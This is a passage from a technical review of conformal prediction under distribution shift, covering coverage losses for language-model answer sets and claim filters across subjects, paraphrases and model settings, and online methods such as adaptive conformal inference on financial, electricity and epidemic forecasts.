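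Jin and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that raises the threshold for molecules unlike the training data. Coverage rose to 89.1% on DILIst and 80.1% on DILIrank 2.0. They calculated that adding second labels at random until the sets reached the same average size would give 88.2% and 79.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from larger sets.

Under this rule, coverage on DILIrank 2.0 was 97.3% for drugs that harm the liver and 64.4% for drugs that don't. The sets rarely left out "harmful" for a harmful drug, but they often contained only "harmful" for a safe one. A different definition of harm may explain some of the lost coverage, since the experiment counted drugs of "less concern" in DILIrank 2.0 as harmful. Before the filtering, DILIst and DILIrank 2.0 had 89 molecules in common, and five of them had different labels in the two collections. That rate of disagreement is too low to account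 for the whole loss, so the new molecules were probably also harder for the network.

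## Language models on unfamiliar subjects and tasks

Users ask language models about more fields than any developer can collect calibration data for. Researchers simulate this by setting a threshold on exam questions in one school subject and measuring coverage on another. They mainly use conformal prediction either to return a set of answer options for a multiple-choice question or to delete doubtful statements from a written answer with a *claim filter*.

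### Answer sets and claim filters

For a multiple-choice question, the experimenter takes the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters, rescales them to add up to one, and treats the model as an ordinary classifier. Coverage is the share of questions whose prediction set contains the correct option, as in image classification.

A written answer can take endless forms, so there is no fixed list of possible labels. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter developed from two 2024 papers, one by Mohri and Hashimoto and one by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès.

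1. A language model splits each answer into single claims.
2. A scorer rates how well the evidence supports each claim. Higher means better supported.
3. For each calibration answer, whose claims already carry true or false labels, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. This is the highest score that any of its false claims received.
4. Treat these cut-offs as calibration scores and compute the threshold τ from them as in split conformal prediction.
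5. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores τ or lower and join the rest into a text.

An answer counts as an error if at least one false claim remains in it. A 90% target therefore means that 90% of answers contain no false claim, not that 90% of claims are true. An empty answer counts as a success, just as a prediction set containing every label always covers the true one.

After filtering, an answer is free of errors exactly when the highest score among its false claims is at most τ. That score corresponds to the true-label score in a frozen-threshold test, so a shift lowers coverage if it pushes the score above τ in more answers. Coverage depends on the number of false claims as well as how convincing they are. If each false claim independently has a 5% chance of scoring above τ, an answer with two false claims fails 10% of the time and an answer with eight fails 34% of the time.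 A filter calibrated on short answers could therefore miss its target on long ones even if the scorer were equally good on both.

### From one exam subject to another

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement with LLaMA-13B, an open model from the same year, on 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. For each question, they averaged the model's probabilities over ten prompts, each starting with a different sample question.

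Coverage was close to the 90% target when the calibration and test questions came from the same subject. It was about 83% when the calibration questions came from high school computer science and the test questions from business ethics. Coverage stayed closer to the target when the two sets came from different subjects among clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology, which are similar in content and in how well the model answers them.

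Even without a shift, the sets were large, averaging from 2.4 of the four options in marketing to 3.7 in formal logic. The seven-point gap is weak evidence on its own. Each subject has only about 100 questions, so the standard error of an 83% coverage figure is nearly four points, and this pair is one of 240.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, repeated the test on a larger scale. They tested 16 open models from 2023 and early 2024, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon, on 10,000 MMLU questions in 17 subjects. Each question had six options, because this version of the benchmark adds "I don't know" and "None of the above". They set a threshold on each subject and tested it on each of the others, which gives 272 ordered pairs.

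Lin and colleagues show the results only as plots. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target. For several models, the median pair was also below the target, so they conclude that more than half of the pairs fell short.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the design. If chemistry needs a threshold of 0.95 for 90% coverage and marketing needs only 0.80, the marketing threshold gives less than 90% coverage on chemistry, and the chemistry threshold gives more than 90% on marketing. The same holds for any two subjects with different thresholds. If all of a subject's questions serve as calibration data in some pairs and as test data in others, at least half of the pairs must reach 90%, however different the subjects are. The median must then be near the target, and the harm from the shift appears in how far coverage falls in the worse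 direction. This asymmetry may also be why the census experiments disagreed about whether a move to another state raises or lowers coverage.

### Weighting the calibration questions by meaning

Lin and colleagues' correction needs a batch of questions from the target subject, but not their answers.

1. A small embedding model turns each question into 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings lie close together.
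2. A classifier learns to tell the target subject's questions from the source's.
3. Each calibration question gets a weight w, the classifier's odds that it comes from the target, adjusted for the sizes of the two samples. Questions that resemble the target's get larger weights.
4. The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights of the calibration questions scoring no higher reach 90% of the total. The total includes an extra weight λ, placed on an infinitely high score.

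λ is the largest calibration weight. If all the weights are 1, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. Standard weighting uses the test question's own weight instead of λ. When the subjects differ a lot, that weight can be so large that every prediction set contains all six options.

The extra weight λ raises the threshold by itself. If λ makes up 5% of the total weight, the threshold is at the 94.7% point of the weighted calibration scores (0.90/0.95) instead of the 90% point. The size of this effect depends on the effective sample size, n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw², which shrinks when a few questions have most of the weight. Lin and colleagues prove that λ's share of the total lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1). The threshold is infinite when this share exceeds 10%, which always happens when n_eff is below 9, can happen when it is between 9 and 81, and never happens above 81.

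The correction raised the median coverage of all 16 models and left fewer pairs far below the target. Lin and colleagues say the prediction sets grew modestly, but they don't report figures for coverage or set size. The results were similar with APS, with two other embedding models and with two other classifiers.

Lin and colleagues found that coverage rose most in the pairs where it had been lowest, and they argue from this that the method corrects for the shift and does not merely enlarge every set. But a plain increase in the threshold could produce the same pattern, because a pair with 70% coverage has far more true-label scores above the threshold that an increase could bring below it than a pair with 98% coverage. Their tests with other values of λ also show that coverage rises with λ, and that with a smaller λ the method may fall short on strongly shifted pairs. They compare their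 method only with ordinary conformal prediction at the same 90% target. A fairer comparison would raise the ordinary threshold until the sets reached the same average size, much as Jin and colleagues did for molecules by adding labels at random.

Their theory also implies that coverage stays close to the intended level if the heavily weighted calibration questions have nearly the same score distribution as the target questions. Similarity in meaning doesn't guarantee this, since a model may answer questions well on one topic and badly on a neighbouring one.

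*SConU* (2025) runs cross-subject tests on a harder benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and uses statistical tests to flag questions for which the model's uncertainty is out of line with the calibration data. It also warns that a single measure of uncertainty can't fully show whether the data are exchangeable.

### What stays fixed between MMLU subjects

Moving from one MMLU subject to another changes the topic and difficulty but keeps the same format of short exam questions with a fixed number of options and one agreed answer. Users of a deployed model write questions in their own way, often leave out information and rarely list the possible answers. Kumar and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest taking the calibration or test data from outside MMLU.

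In another respect, the test is harsher than deployment, because few developers would calibrate on a single school subject. Mixing many subjects makes it less likely that the threshold is far too low for the next one. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses this more realistic design, calibrating on 16 MMLU categories together and evaluating each one separately. The cross-subject gaps are good evidence that a threshold depends on how hard the questions are for the model, but the coverage a product loses in deployment could be larger or smaller than these gaps.

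The cross-subject tests also cannot show the effect of *contamination*, which happens when benchmark questions appear in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the calibration questions gives their correct options unusually high probabilities, so the threshold is too strict for new questions. But a model that has seen one MMLU subject has probably seen the others, so the calibration and test questions may be contaminated to a similar degree. Measuring the effect would require calibrating on the public questions and testing on newly written ones, which neither Kumar and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues did.

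### Reworded questions

In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of the questions. They set thresholds on human-written questions, then tested on versions paraphrased by a language model. Each test used 3,000 six-option questions and a 90% coverage target. The table gives coverage in per cent with the threshold score and, after the slash, the average number of options in a set.

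| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 89.0 / 2.63 | 86.5 / 2.75 |
| Phi-3-small, MMLU | 91.0 / 5.65 | 88.7 / 5.55 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 89.6 / 2.18 | 89.8 / 2.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 90.5 / 1.56 | 88.6 / 1.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, HellaSwag (common sense) | 89.7 / 1.66 | 89.2 / 1.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, HaluDial (dialogue) | 99.0 / 5.72 | 99.1 / 5.72 |
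| Qwen3-8B, HaluSum (summaries) | 89.3 / 2.52 | 88.2 / 2.61 |

Paraphrasing lowered coverage by at most 2.5 points across seven comparisons. Coverage had little room to fall on HaluDial, where the prediction sets contained almost all the answer options. In the same comparisons, coverage fell by 1.6 to 5.9 points with a score that averages the model's probabilities over several paraphrases, although averaging might be expected to make the score steadier.

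Xin and colleagues' own score comes from a small classifier trained on the language model's internal activations, averaged over paraphrases. It covered between 90.0% and 95.9% of the reworded questions, with smaller sets than the threshold score in every row. The classifier accounts for most of the reduction in set size, but it needed about 4,000 labelled questions from the same benchmark. The procedure also discarded malformed paraphrases, so misspellings, slang and other languages could reduce coverage more than these paraphrases did.

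### The same model with different settings

A provider can change a model without telling its users, for example by replacing it with a new version or by storing its weights at lower precision to save memory (*quantization*). Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested changes of this kind on eight small models. They combined three levels of precision with four settings of *temperature*, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities, to get twelve configurations. The benchmarks stayed the same, as did the weights apart from their precision.

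The table gives coverage in per cent, averaged over the eight models running at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The thresholds came either from the same configuration or from one of the other eleven. The results use the threshold score and a coverage target of 90%.

| Benchmark | Same configuration | Average of the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2 | 63.9 | 50.8 |
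| CommonsenseQA | 91.2 | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 82.7 |

On a fourth benchmark, MobileActions, coverage fell by only a few points on average. The effect also varied between models. On DBpedia-14, the worst-case coverage, averaged over the four running temperatures, was 22% for one model and 89% for another.

A change in temperature alone can lower coverage. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the threshold for inclusion is a probability of 0.05, the third option is in the set at the old temperature but not at the new one. The ranking of the options hasn't changed, so an accuracy check would not reveal the problem. Raising the temperature usually makes the sets larger than necessary.

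Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either precision or temperature is enough to cause a loss of coverage. Their averages don't establish this for precision, because nine of the eleven mismatched configurations also differ in temperature, so the large losses may come mostly from temperature. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) report in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* that their own method was robust to quantization but needed recalibration after a change of prompt.

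Using the largest of the twelve thresholds restored coverage in nearly every case but made the prediction sets larger. It only works if the developer knows the possible configurations in advance. Doula and Mühlhäuser did not test a real version update, which changes the model's weights. Such a test would keep the threshold fixed and run the same questions through the old and new versions.

### A different mix of questions

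Salem and colleagues studied *selective answering*, in which the model answers a question or abstains. An error is a wrong answer among the questions it chose to answer, so this is a different guarantee from coverage. They calibrated three small models on half of 1,172 school science questions and allowed an error rate of 10%, with a 5% chance of exceeding it. When the test questions had the same mix as the calibration questions, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of 500 random splits, already more than promised. After a change in the proportions of easy and hard questions, violations occurred in up to 47% of trials. (The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since the paper describes the 47% both as a violation of the overall budget and as a violation of the budget for individual groups.)

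The mix of questions sometimes matters less. In a hallucination-detection experiment in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), ordinary conformal prediction stayed roughly on target, though its results varied more than those of the adapted method.

### Claim filters on other models' claims

Chen and colleagues tested claim filters in *retrieval-augmented generation*, where the language model is given reference texts to work from. The tasks were writing biographies, solving mathematics problems and answering questions that people had typed into a search engine. They calibrated one filter on 50 examples from Mohri and Hashimoto's work, in which GPT-4 wrote the claims and people labelled them, and another on 50 answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. They then compared the two filters on claims written by Qwen3-4B.

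With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially at high targets and most clearly in mathematics. The results appear only as plots. Some filters that used a separate model to check whether the reference supports each claim seemed robust, but they deleted many true claims. They also behaved differently when Chen and colleagues switched to other small models.

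The claims being compared were written by different models and also labelled differently. People labelled the GPT-4 examples, while Chen and colleagues used another language model, gpt-5-nano, to label claims in their own experiments. Part of the gap may therefore come from different standards for what counts as true, as in the medical cohorts. With only 50 calibration examples, chance could also explain part of it.

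Chen and colleagues then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The more claims they replaced, the more often a false claim survived the filter. The highest-score rule predicts this, because more false claims give each answer more chances to fail. At very high targets the success rate could recover, but only because the filter deleted so many claims.

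They also tried adding false claims to the calibration answers. With 25% false claims in the test answers, a filter calibrated with 10% was still far below its target. A filter calibrated with 25% reached the target but returned many more empty answers. To reach the target this way, a developer would have to know the rate of false claims in advance.

These experiments change where the claims come from and how many are false. A test more like the MMLU ones would calibrate a filter on biographies and use it on mathematics. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes Liu and Wu's extension of the filter, which gives guarantees within groups of prompts. That would protect against a change in the mix of known groups, but not against a new kind of prompt.

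Newer systems search several times before they answer, so the evidence they find depends on the model's earlier choices. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes judging filters by whether every surviving claim has support and how much of the answer survives. Rehman (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested filters on GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, letting the model decide whether to keep searching. With stricter targets, answers were better supported on three question-answering benchmarks, but fewer claims survived and more answers were empty. A filter that misses its target after a shift could show the same trend, because a stricter threshold removes more false claims either way.

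## Online conformal methods on data streams that drift

A power company that forecasts tomorrow's electricity price soon learns the true price and can correct its threshold before the next forecast. *Online conformal methods* make this correction after every outcome. They work without exchangeability and without knowing what kind of shift is under way, but their guarantee is weaker. It covers the average miss rate over a long run but, as *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out, not the miss rate at any single step. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) explain in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* that if the data can change in any way at all, only infinite intervals can guarantee coverage at every step.

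Most of these methods adjust the threshold and take the underlying model as given, according to *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026).

### The update rule and its bound

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method on which most others build, *adaptive conformal inference* (ACI). It keeps a working miss rate α(t), which usually starts at the target α. At step t, the prediction set contains every value whose score is at most the 1 − α(t) quantile of the calibration scores. Once the true outcome arrives, err(t) is 1 if the set missed it and 0 if the set contained it, and the rule is

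α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

The *step size* γ controls how strongly the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next set. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α(t) stays level only when one set in ten misses.

The long-run guarantee takes three steps to derive.

1. Adding up the updates from step 1 to step T gives α(T+1) = α(1) + γ × the sum of (α − err(t)). Rearranged, the average miss rate minus α equals (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).
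2. α(t) can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every value and can't miss, so the next update raises α(t). Above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. One step moves α(t) by less than γ, so it stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
3. The difference between α(1) and α(T+1) is therefore at most max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ, and the average miss rate differs from α by at most

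(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

The argument uses no property of the data, so the bound holds for any sequence, even one an opponent chooses to make the forecasts fail. With γ = 0.005 and α(1) = 0.1, the deviation is at most 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000. For a daily stock forecast, 10,000 steps is about 40 years of trading.

The 0.18 applies only to excess coverage. Excess misses lower α(t), which starts at 0.1 and can't fall much below 0, so the same derivation limits the shortfall in coverage to (0.1 + 0.0045) / (0.005T). That is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.2 after 10,000. Coverage over the first 1,000 steps is therefore between 87.9% and 100% for any data stream.

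The guarantee depends on the infinite sets, and a method can meet it with sets that are never useful. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a method that alternates between the full set and the empty set in the right proportion. If it repeatedly returns the full set nine times and then the empty set once, its coverage is exactly 90% on any data.

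ACI can behave a little like this when γ is large. With γ = 0.05 and a 90% target, three misses in a row lower α(t) from 0.1 to −0.035. Each hit then raises it by only 0.005, so the method returns seven infinite intervals before α(t) is back at 0. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that with any fixed step size, the method returns empty or full sets infinitely often, even on independent data with no shift.

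### What local coverage can show

A method could also meet the long-run bound by covering every outcome for five years and far too few in the sixth. Researchers therefore report *local coverage*, the share of outcomes covered in a moving window of, for example, 500 steps.

The first step of the derivation applies to any window as well as to the whole stream. The miss rate in a window of w steps, minus α, equals the fall in α(t) over the window divided by γw. With γ = 0.005 and 500 steps, a fall of 0.1 in α(t) corresponds to a coverage shortfall of four points. Local coverage can't drop much further than that unless α(t) was well above 0.1 when the window began. A larger γ tightens this limit in proportion, so a method can achieve good local coverage just by reacting more strongly, but its set widths become erratic. The cycle of nine full sets and one empty set has exactly the target coverage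 in every window of ten steps.

### Stock prices and election night

Gibbs and Candès first tested ACI on the daily volatility of individual stocks, defined as the square of the day's relative price change. They refitted a standard volatility model every day to the previous 1,250 trading days and took the calibration scores from the same period. The target coverage was 90%, and γ was 0.005.

The non-adaptive comparison kept α(t) at 0.1 but recalibrated its threshold every day on the scores of the latest 1,250 days, or about five years of labels. Even so, its local coverage over 500 days swung far from 90%. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, it failed to cover the volatility of the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's local coverage stayed within the range expected from independent misses at a rate of 10%, for which the standard deviation over 500 days is 1.3 percentage points.

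Gibbs and Candès show results for four of the twelve stocks they tested. They say they chose these four because the non-adaptive method clearly failed on them, so the size of the failure is typical only of the bad cases. ACI did well on all twelve.

The result also depended on the score. The main experiment divided each forecast error by the predicted volatility, which keeps the scores on a similar scale in calm and turbulent years. Without this division, ACI's local coverage varied much more at the same step size γ. A larger γ reduced this variation, but a user would have to know in advance to use a larger step size with that score.

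The second experiment simulated the night of the 2020 US presidential election, when *The Washington Post* used conformalised quantile regression to predict vote totals. Gibbs and Candès predicted the number of votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 counties from demographic data. They ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west, and at random within each zone. The non-adaptive method's local coverage over 300 counties dropped sharply when the stream moved to a new time zone, while ACI kept it near 90%. The experiment did not reproduce the true reporting order, in which large urban counties tend to report later than small rural ones.

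Both experiments show their results as curves, so the size of the non-adaptive method's losses can't be given precisely.

### Choosing the step size

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, studied how γ affects the intervals. In a simulated stream where each forecast error depended strongly on the previous one, coverage over 500 test points was 72.6% with γ = 0, 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05. The distribution of the errors didn't change over the stream, but the strong dependence between neighbouring errors was enough to make the method without updates (γ = 0) miss many points in a row.

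They also derived the cost of updating when nothing is wrong. On exchangeable data, ACI's intervals are on average wider than ordinary conformal intervals, by an amount that grows in proportion to γ. For normally distributed errors and γ = 0.03, their formula gives 1.6% extra width at a 90% target. (They attach this figure to a 99% target, where the formula gives about 9%.)

Since nobody knows the best γ beforehand, several methods run many copies of ACI, called *experts*, with different values of γ and combine them. AgACI, from Zaffran and colleagues, weights each copy by its performance over the whole stream so far. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) proposed dynamically tuned ACI (DtACI), which favours recent performance.

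1. Run eight copies of ACI with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, each double the one before.
2. After each outcome, compute every copy's *quantile loss*, a penalty that is lowest on average when α(t) is at the level that gives the target coverage.
3. Shrink each copy's weight according to its loss, then share a small part of the total weight equally, so that no copy drops out for good.
4. Use the weighted average of the eight values of α(t) for the next prediction set.

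In simulations, AgACI and DtACI differed when the rate of drift changed. AgACI was slow to increase its step size after a stable period, and never reduced it when the stream became stable again. DtACI adjusted in both directions, but its coverage was slightly worse on a stream with no shift. DtACI also loses the exact long-run guarantee unless its settings decay over time, although Gibbs and Candès found the resulting bias too small to matter in all their examples.

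On four stocks, both methods kept coverage close to 90% over 500-day windows, whether or not the score divided the error by the predicted volatility. Neither showed the sensitivity to the score that ACI with a fixed step had shown. The only visible difference was a short period around the 2009 crisis, when AgACI reacted late to the jump in Fannie Mae's volatility.

They also forecast COVID-19 cases a week ahead in four large urban counties, measuring coverage over 200 steps. Keeping α(t) fixed led to large swings in some counties and a constant bias in others. Both adaptive methods corrected these errors.

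### French electricity prices

Zaffran and colleagues tested ACI and AgACI on French electricity prices, which a daily auction sets for each hour of the next day. They used hourly data from 2016 to 2019, fitted a separate random forest for each hour of the day, and predicted 2019 prices with a 90% coverage target.

Here, the non-adaptive methods gave intervals that were too wide and covered more than 90% of prices. Their thresholds still reflected the peaks of autumn 2016, when prices reached €800 per megawatt-hour, whereas the 2019 average was about €40. Refitting the model and recalibrating on newer data reduced the excess. ACI with γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05 had the narrowest intervals with correct coverage. AgACI covered slightly more than 90%, and its intervals were a little wider than those of ACI with a well-chosen step size but narrower than those of the version without updates.

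Coverage was never at risk, so the benefit of updating was narrower intervals. The paper compares the methods by median width because infinite intervals make the average undefined. A few infinite intervals do not change the median, so a method can score well and still sometimes return an interval that is useless to a trader.

### Is the method learning or only reacting?

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* raised a more basic objection to ACI, that it might reach the right coverage only by correcting past errors. Its sets could be too wide on some days and too narrow on others, so that the errors cancel out and α(t) never settles near the right level for the day.

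Gibbs and Candès tested DtACI for this on the stock data by grouping the days by the value of α(t) and computing coverage in each group. A method that only reacts would cover too much on days when α(t) is low, because the sets are wider than necessary, and too little on days when it is high. Coverage was close to 90% in most groups, which is good evidence that DtACI tracks the right level on these four stocks, at least with the score that divides by the predicted volatility.

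The method in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* targets this kind of coverage, separately for each threshold value. But in the same experiments it adapted little to changes in the data and often performed almost the same as a fixed α(t). On the COVID-19 data, its coverage was inconsistent across the four counties. Gibbs and Candès adapted the method for their comparison, so its original form might do better.

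### Thousands of short series

Bhatnagar and colleagues published the most detailed figures, from 5,111 series. Most of the series come from the M4 competition, a forecasting contest with data from finance, industry, demography and other fields. They tested on the last 120 points of each series, so every method had little time to adapt.

Strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP) starts a new expert at every step and gives each one a limited lifetime. Lifetimes are proportional to the largest power of two that divides the starting step, so an expert that starts at step 8 lasts eight times as long as one that starts at step 7. At any moment, the method combines a few experts with short memories and a few with long ones, and an expert that began after a sudden change is unaffected by earlier data. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that, on every stretch of the stream, the method's quantile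 loss exceeds that of the best fixed threshold for that stretch by at most a bounded amount. This rules out alternating full and empty sets, which gives the right coverage but a high loss.

The table gives their results for the 4,227 daily M4 series with a 90% coverage target. Each cell lists coverage in per cent, the median interval width on series rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the worst local error in percentage points. The worst local error is the largest gap between the miss rate and 10% in any 20-step window, averaged over all series. The columns are three forecasting models: boosted trees, ARIMA, and Prophet, which predicts from the date alone.

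| Method | Boosted trees | ARIMA | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile of all past scores | 76.9 / 0.184 / 47 | 89.6 / 0.122 / 29 | 59.9 / 0.349 / 61 |
| DtACI | 84.6 / 0.169 / 31 | 88.6 / 0.101 / 26 | 76.7 / 0.344 / 40 |
| DtACI, setting the threshold directly | 87.5 / 0.169 / 24 | 89.1 / 0.103 / 24 | 86.6 / 0.352 / 21 |
| SAOCP | 86.9 / 0.162 / 21 | 87.5 / 0.093 / 24 | 86.7 / 0.349 / 17 |

(Bhatnagar and colleagues use an earlier name for DtACI, FACI.)

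The method in the first row adds each new score to the calibration set but doesn't adjust when its intervals miss. With the two weaker forecasters, it lost 13 and 30 points of coverage. SAOCP recovered most of that loss, with narrower intervals for boosted trees and equally wide ones for Prophet. It can cover more without wider intervals on average because it widens them when the errors are large.

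The second and third rows differ because the two versions of ACI adjust different things. The original adjusts which quantile of the past scores it uses as the threshold. If the forecaster gets so much worse that new errors exceed all old ones, even the highest finite quantile is too low, and only an infinite interval would cover. The direct version raises or lowers the threshold itself, so it can go beyond the largest past score by a finite amount. On Prophet's forecasts, this raised coverage by ten points.

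None of the methods reached 90% coverage on these daily series. With ARIMA, the simple method came closest to the target. SAOCP's intervals were 24% narrower, but their coverage was two percentage points lower. Bhatnagar and colleagues count any coverage between 85% and 95% as acceptable when they rank the methods by width, so part of SAOCP's advantage in width comes from covering slightly less than the target.

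Even if misses occurred independently at exactly 10%, the local error in the worst window of 20 in a series of 120 would average about 14 points. On the hourly M4 series, SAOCP's local error was close to this baseline, at 14.3 points with both boosted trees and Prophet. On the daily series it was 17 to 24 points, which left room for improvement.

### Forecasting the error itself

The methods so far respond only after a miss. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani combined this reaction to misses with a forecast of the next score. Their method borrows the structure of a *PID controller*, which is commonly used to keep a room at a set temperature or a car at a set speed. Each of the controller's three parts deals with a different aspect of the error.

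- The proportional part raises the threshold after a miss and lowers it after a hit. They call it *quantile tracking*: q(t+1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α), with q as the threshold and η as the step size.
- The integral part looks at the running total of misses above or below the target. It makes small corrections while the total is small and very large ones when it grows, which secures the long-run guarantee even for scores without an upper limit.
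- The derivative part is a second model, the *scorecaster*, which predicts the next score's quantile from past data, so the threshold can rise before the misses begin.

For quantile tracking alone, long-run coverage differs from its target by at most (b + η)/(ηT) after T steps if all scores lie between −b and b. With η fixed at a tenth of b, this bound is 11/T, or 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps. The tracker never returns infinite sets after a run of misses. ACI is the special case that tracks a quantile level instead of the threshold.

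They tested the full controller on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, from late 2020 to late 2022, with a target coverage of 80%. The underlying forecasts came from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, whose combined model the US Centers for Disease Control used in its official communications. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the combined model's own intervals missed 8 of 10 consecutive weeks, for 20% coverage. The controller's intervals missed 3 of the 10, for 70% coverage. The scorecaster had learned from other states, where the same wave had already led forecasts to underestimate deaths.

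Ten weeks are a small sample, and Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani chose this period because the original forecasts failed there. An 80% interval should miss about two weeks in ten. The original forecasts missed eight, far more than chance would explain, while the controller missed three, so its 70% coverage is compatible with the target. The original intervals had no conformal correction, so the experiment can't show how much the scorecaster improved on a simpler online method.

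The Australian test compared the controller with ACI on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales from May 1996 to December 1998. The target coverage was 90%, and local coverage was measured over windows of 50 half-hours, about one day. ACI sometimes produced very large or infinite intervals. The controller closely followed the daily rise and fall of demand and kept its coverage near the target without such intervals.

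The experimental design favoured the controller. The forecasting model was retrained only once a day and predicted the whole day at once, while the scorecaster was refitted every half-hour and accounted for the daily cycle. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a second forecaster correcting the first one's errors. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani acknowledge that such large gains should appear only when the original forecaster is imperfect.

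### Steps that shrink

When the data stop drifting, a fixed step size keeps moving the threshold even after it reaches the correct value. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* shrinks the step over time, so the threshold converges to the correct value when the data are independent and come from one distribution. The long-run coverage guarantee still holds, even on adversarial data, if the steps shrink slowly enough. The paper also reports more stable results on real series.

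*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that a step size proportional to 1/√t may be too small by the time the data shift, since after 10,000 time steps it is a hundredth of its initial size. In simulations with 10,000 time steps, *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) found that large fixed step sizes adapted quickly but made the threshold fluctuate, while small or decaying ones kept it steady but adapted slowly.

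### Later comparisons

Newer papers often include these methods as baselines, but usually to show that a new method does better, so the comparisons aren't fully independent. They do reveal conditions under which the older methods perform poorly.

*Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) tested DtACI on forecasts several steps ahead, where feedback comes late. On synthetic data with two drastic shifts, DtACI was very unstable and produced overly wide intervals. On automobile indicators, its coverage was good but its intervals were wide. On stock data, it had the narrowest intervals and the worst coverage of all the methods. ECI, another recent method in the comparison, consistently gave narrow intervals but gave up a lot of coverage to do so.

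*Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) instead criticizes DtACI and similar methods as purely reactive, and argues for anticipating changes where a model of the stream allows it. This approach is close to the idea behind the scorecaster and helps only when the changes are predictable.

The stock results differ from those of Gibbs and Candès, who found DtACI's local coverage almost as good as it would be if misses were independent. They forecast one day ahead, so each outcome was available before the next prediction. The delay in observing outcomes in the stock experiment is the most plausible reason for the difference, though the scores and forecasting models also differ.

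### Late, missing and wrong labels

All the bounds above assume that the outcome of one step arrives before the next prediction. This is true of the French price auction, because today's prices are public when the forecaster predicts tomorrow's. The assumption fails for loan defaults, medical outcomes and any forecast several weeks ahead. Gibbs and Candès listed delayed labels as an open problem in 2021, and much of the 2026 literature deals with them.

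Delayed labels barely harm long-run average coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows that, among outcomes that have arrived, the total of excess misses still depends only on where α(t) starts and ends. But α(t) can overshoot by up to D times as much, where D is the maximum delay. For ACI with γ = 0.005 and labels 30 steps late, the largest possible coverage shortfall after 1,000 outcomes rises from 2.1 to 4.7 percentage points.

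Late labels affect short-term behaviour much more. Suppose that γ is 0.05, labels arrive 30 steps late, and a sudden shift makes half of all finite intervals miss. The method cannot react for the first 30 steps. Each new result then lowers α(t) by 0.02 on average, so after about five more steps α(t) reaches 0 and the intervals become infinite. The results of the last 30 finite intervals have yet to arrive, and they lower α(t) to about −0.6. Each hit raises it by only 0.005, so the method returns about 150 infinite intervals before it recovers.

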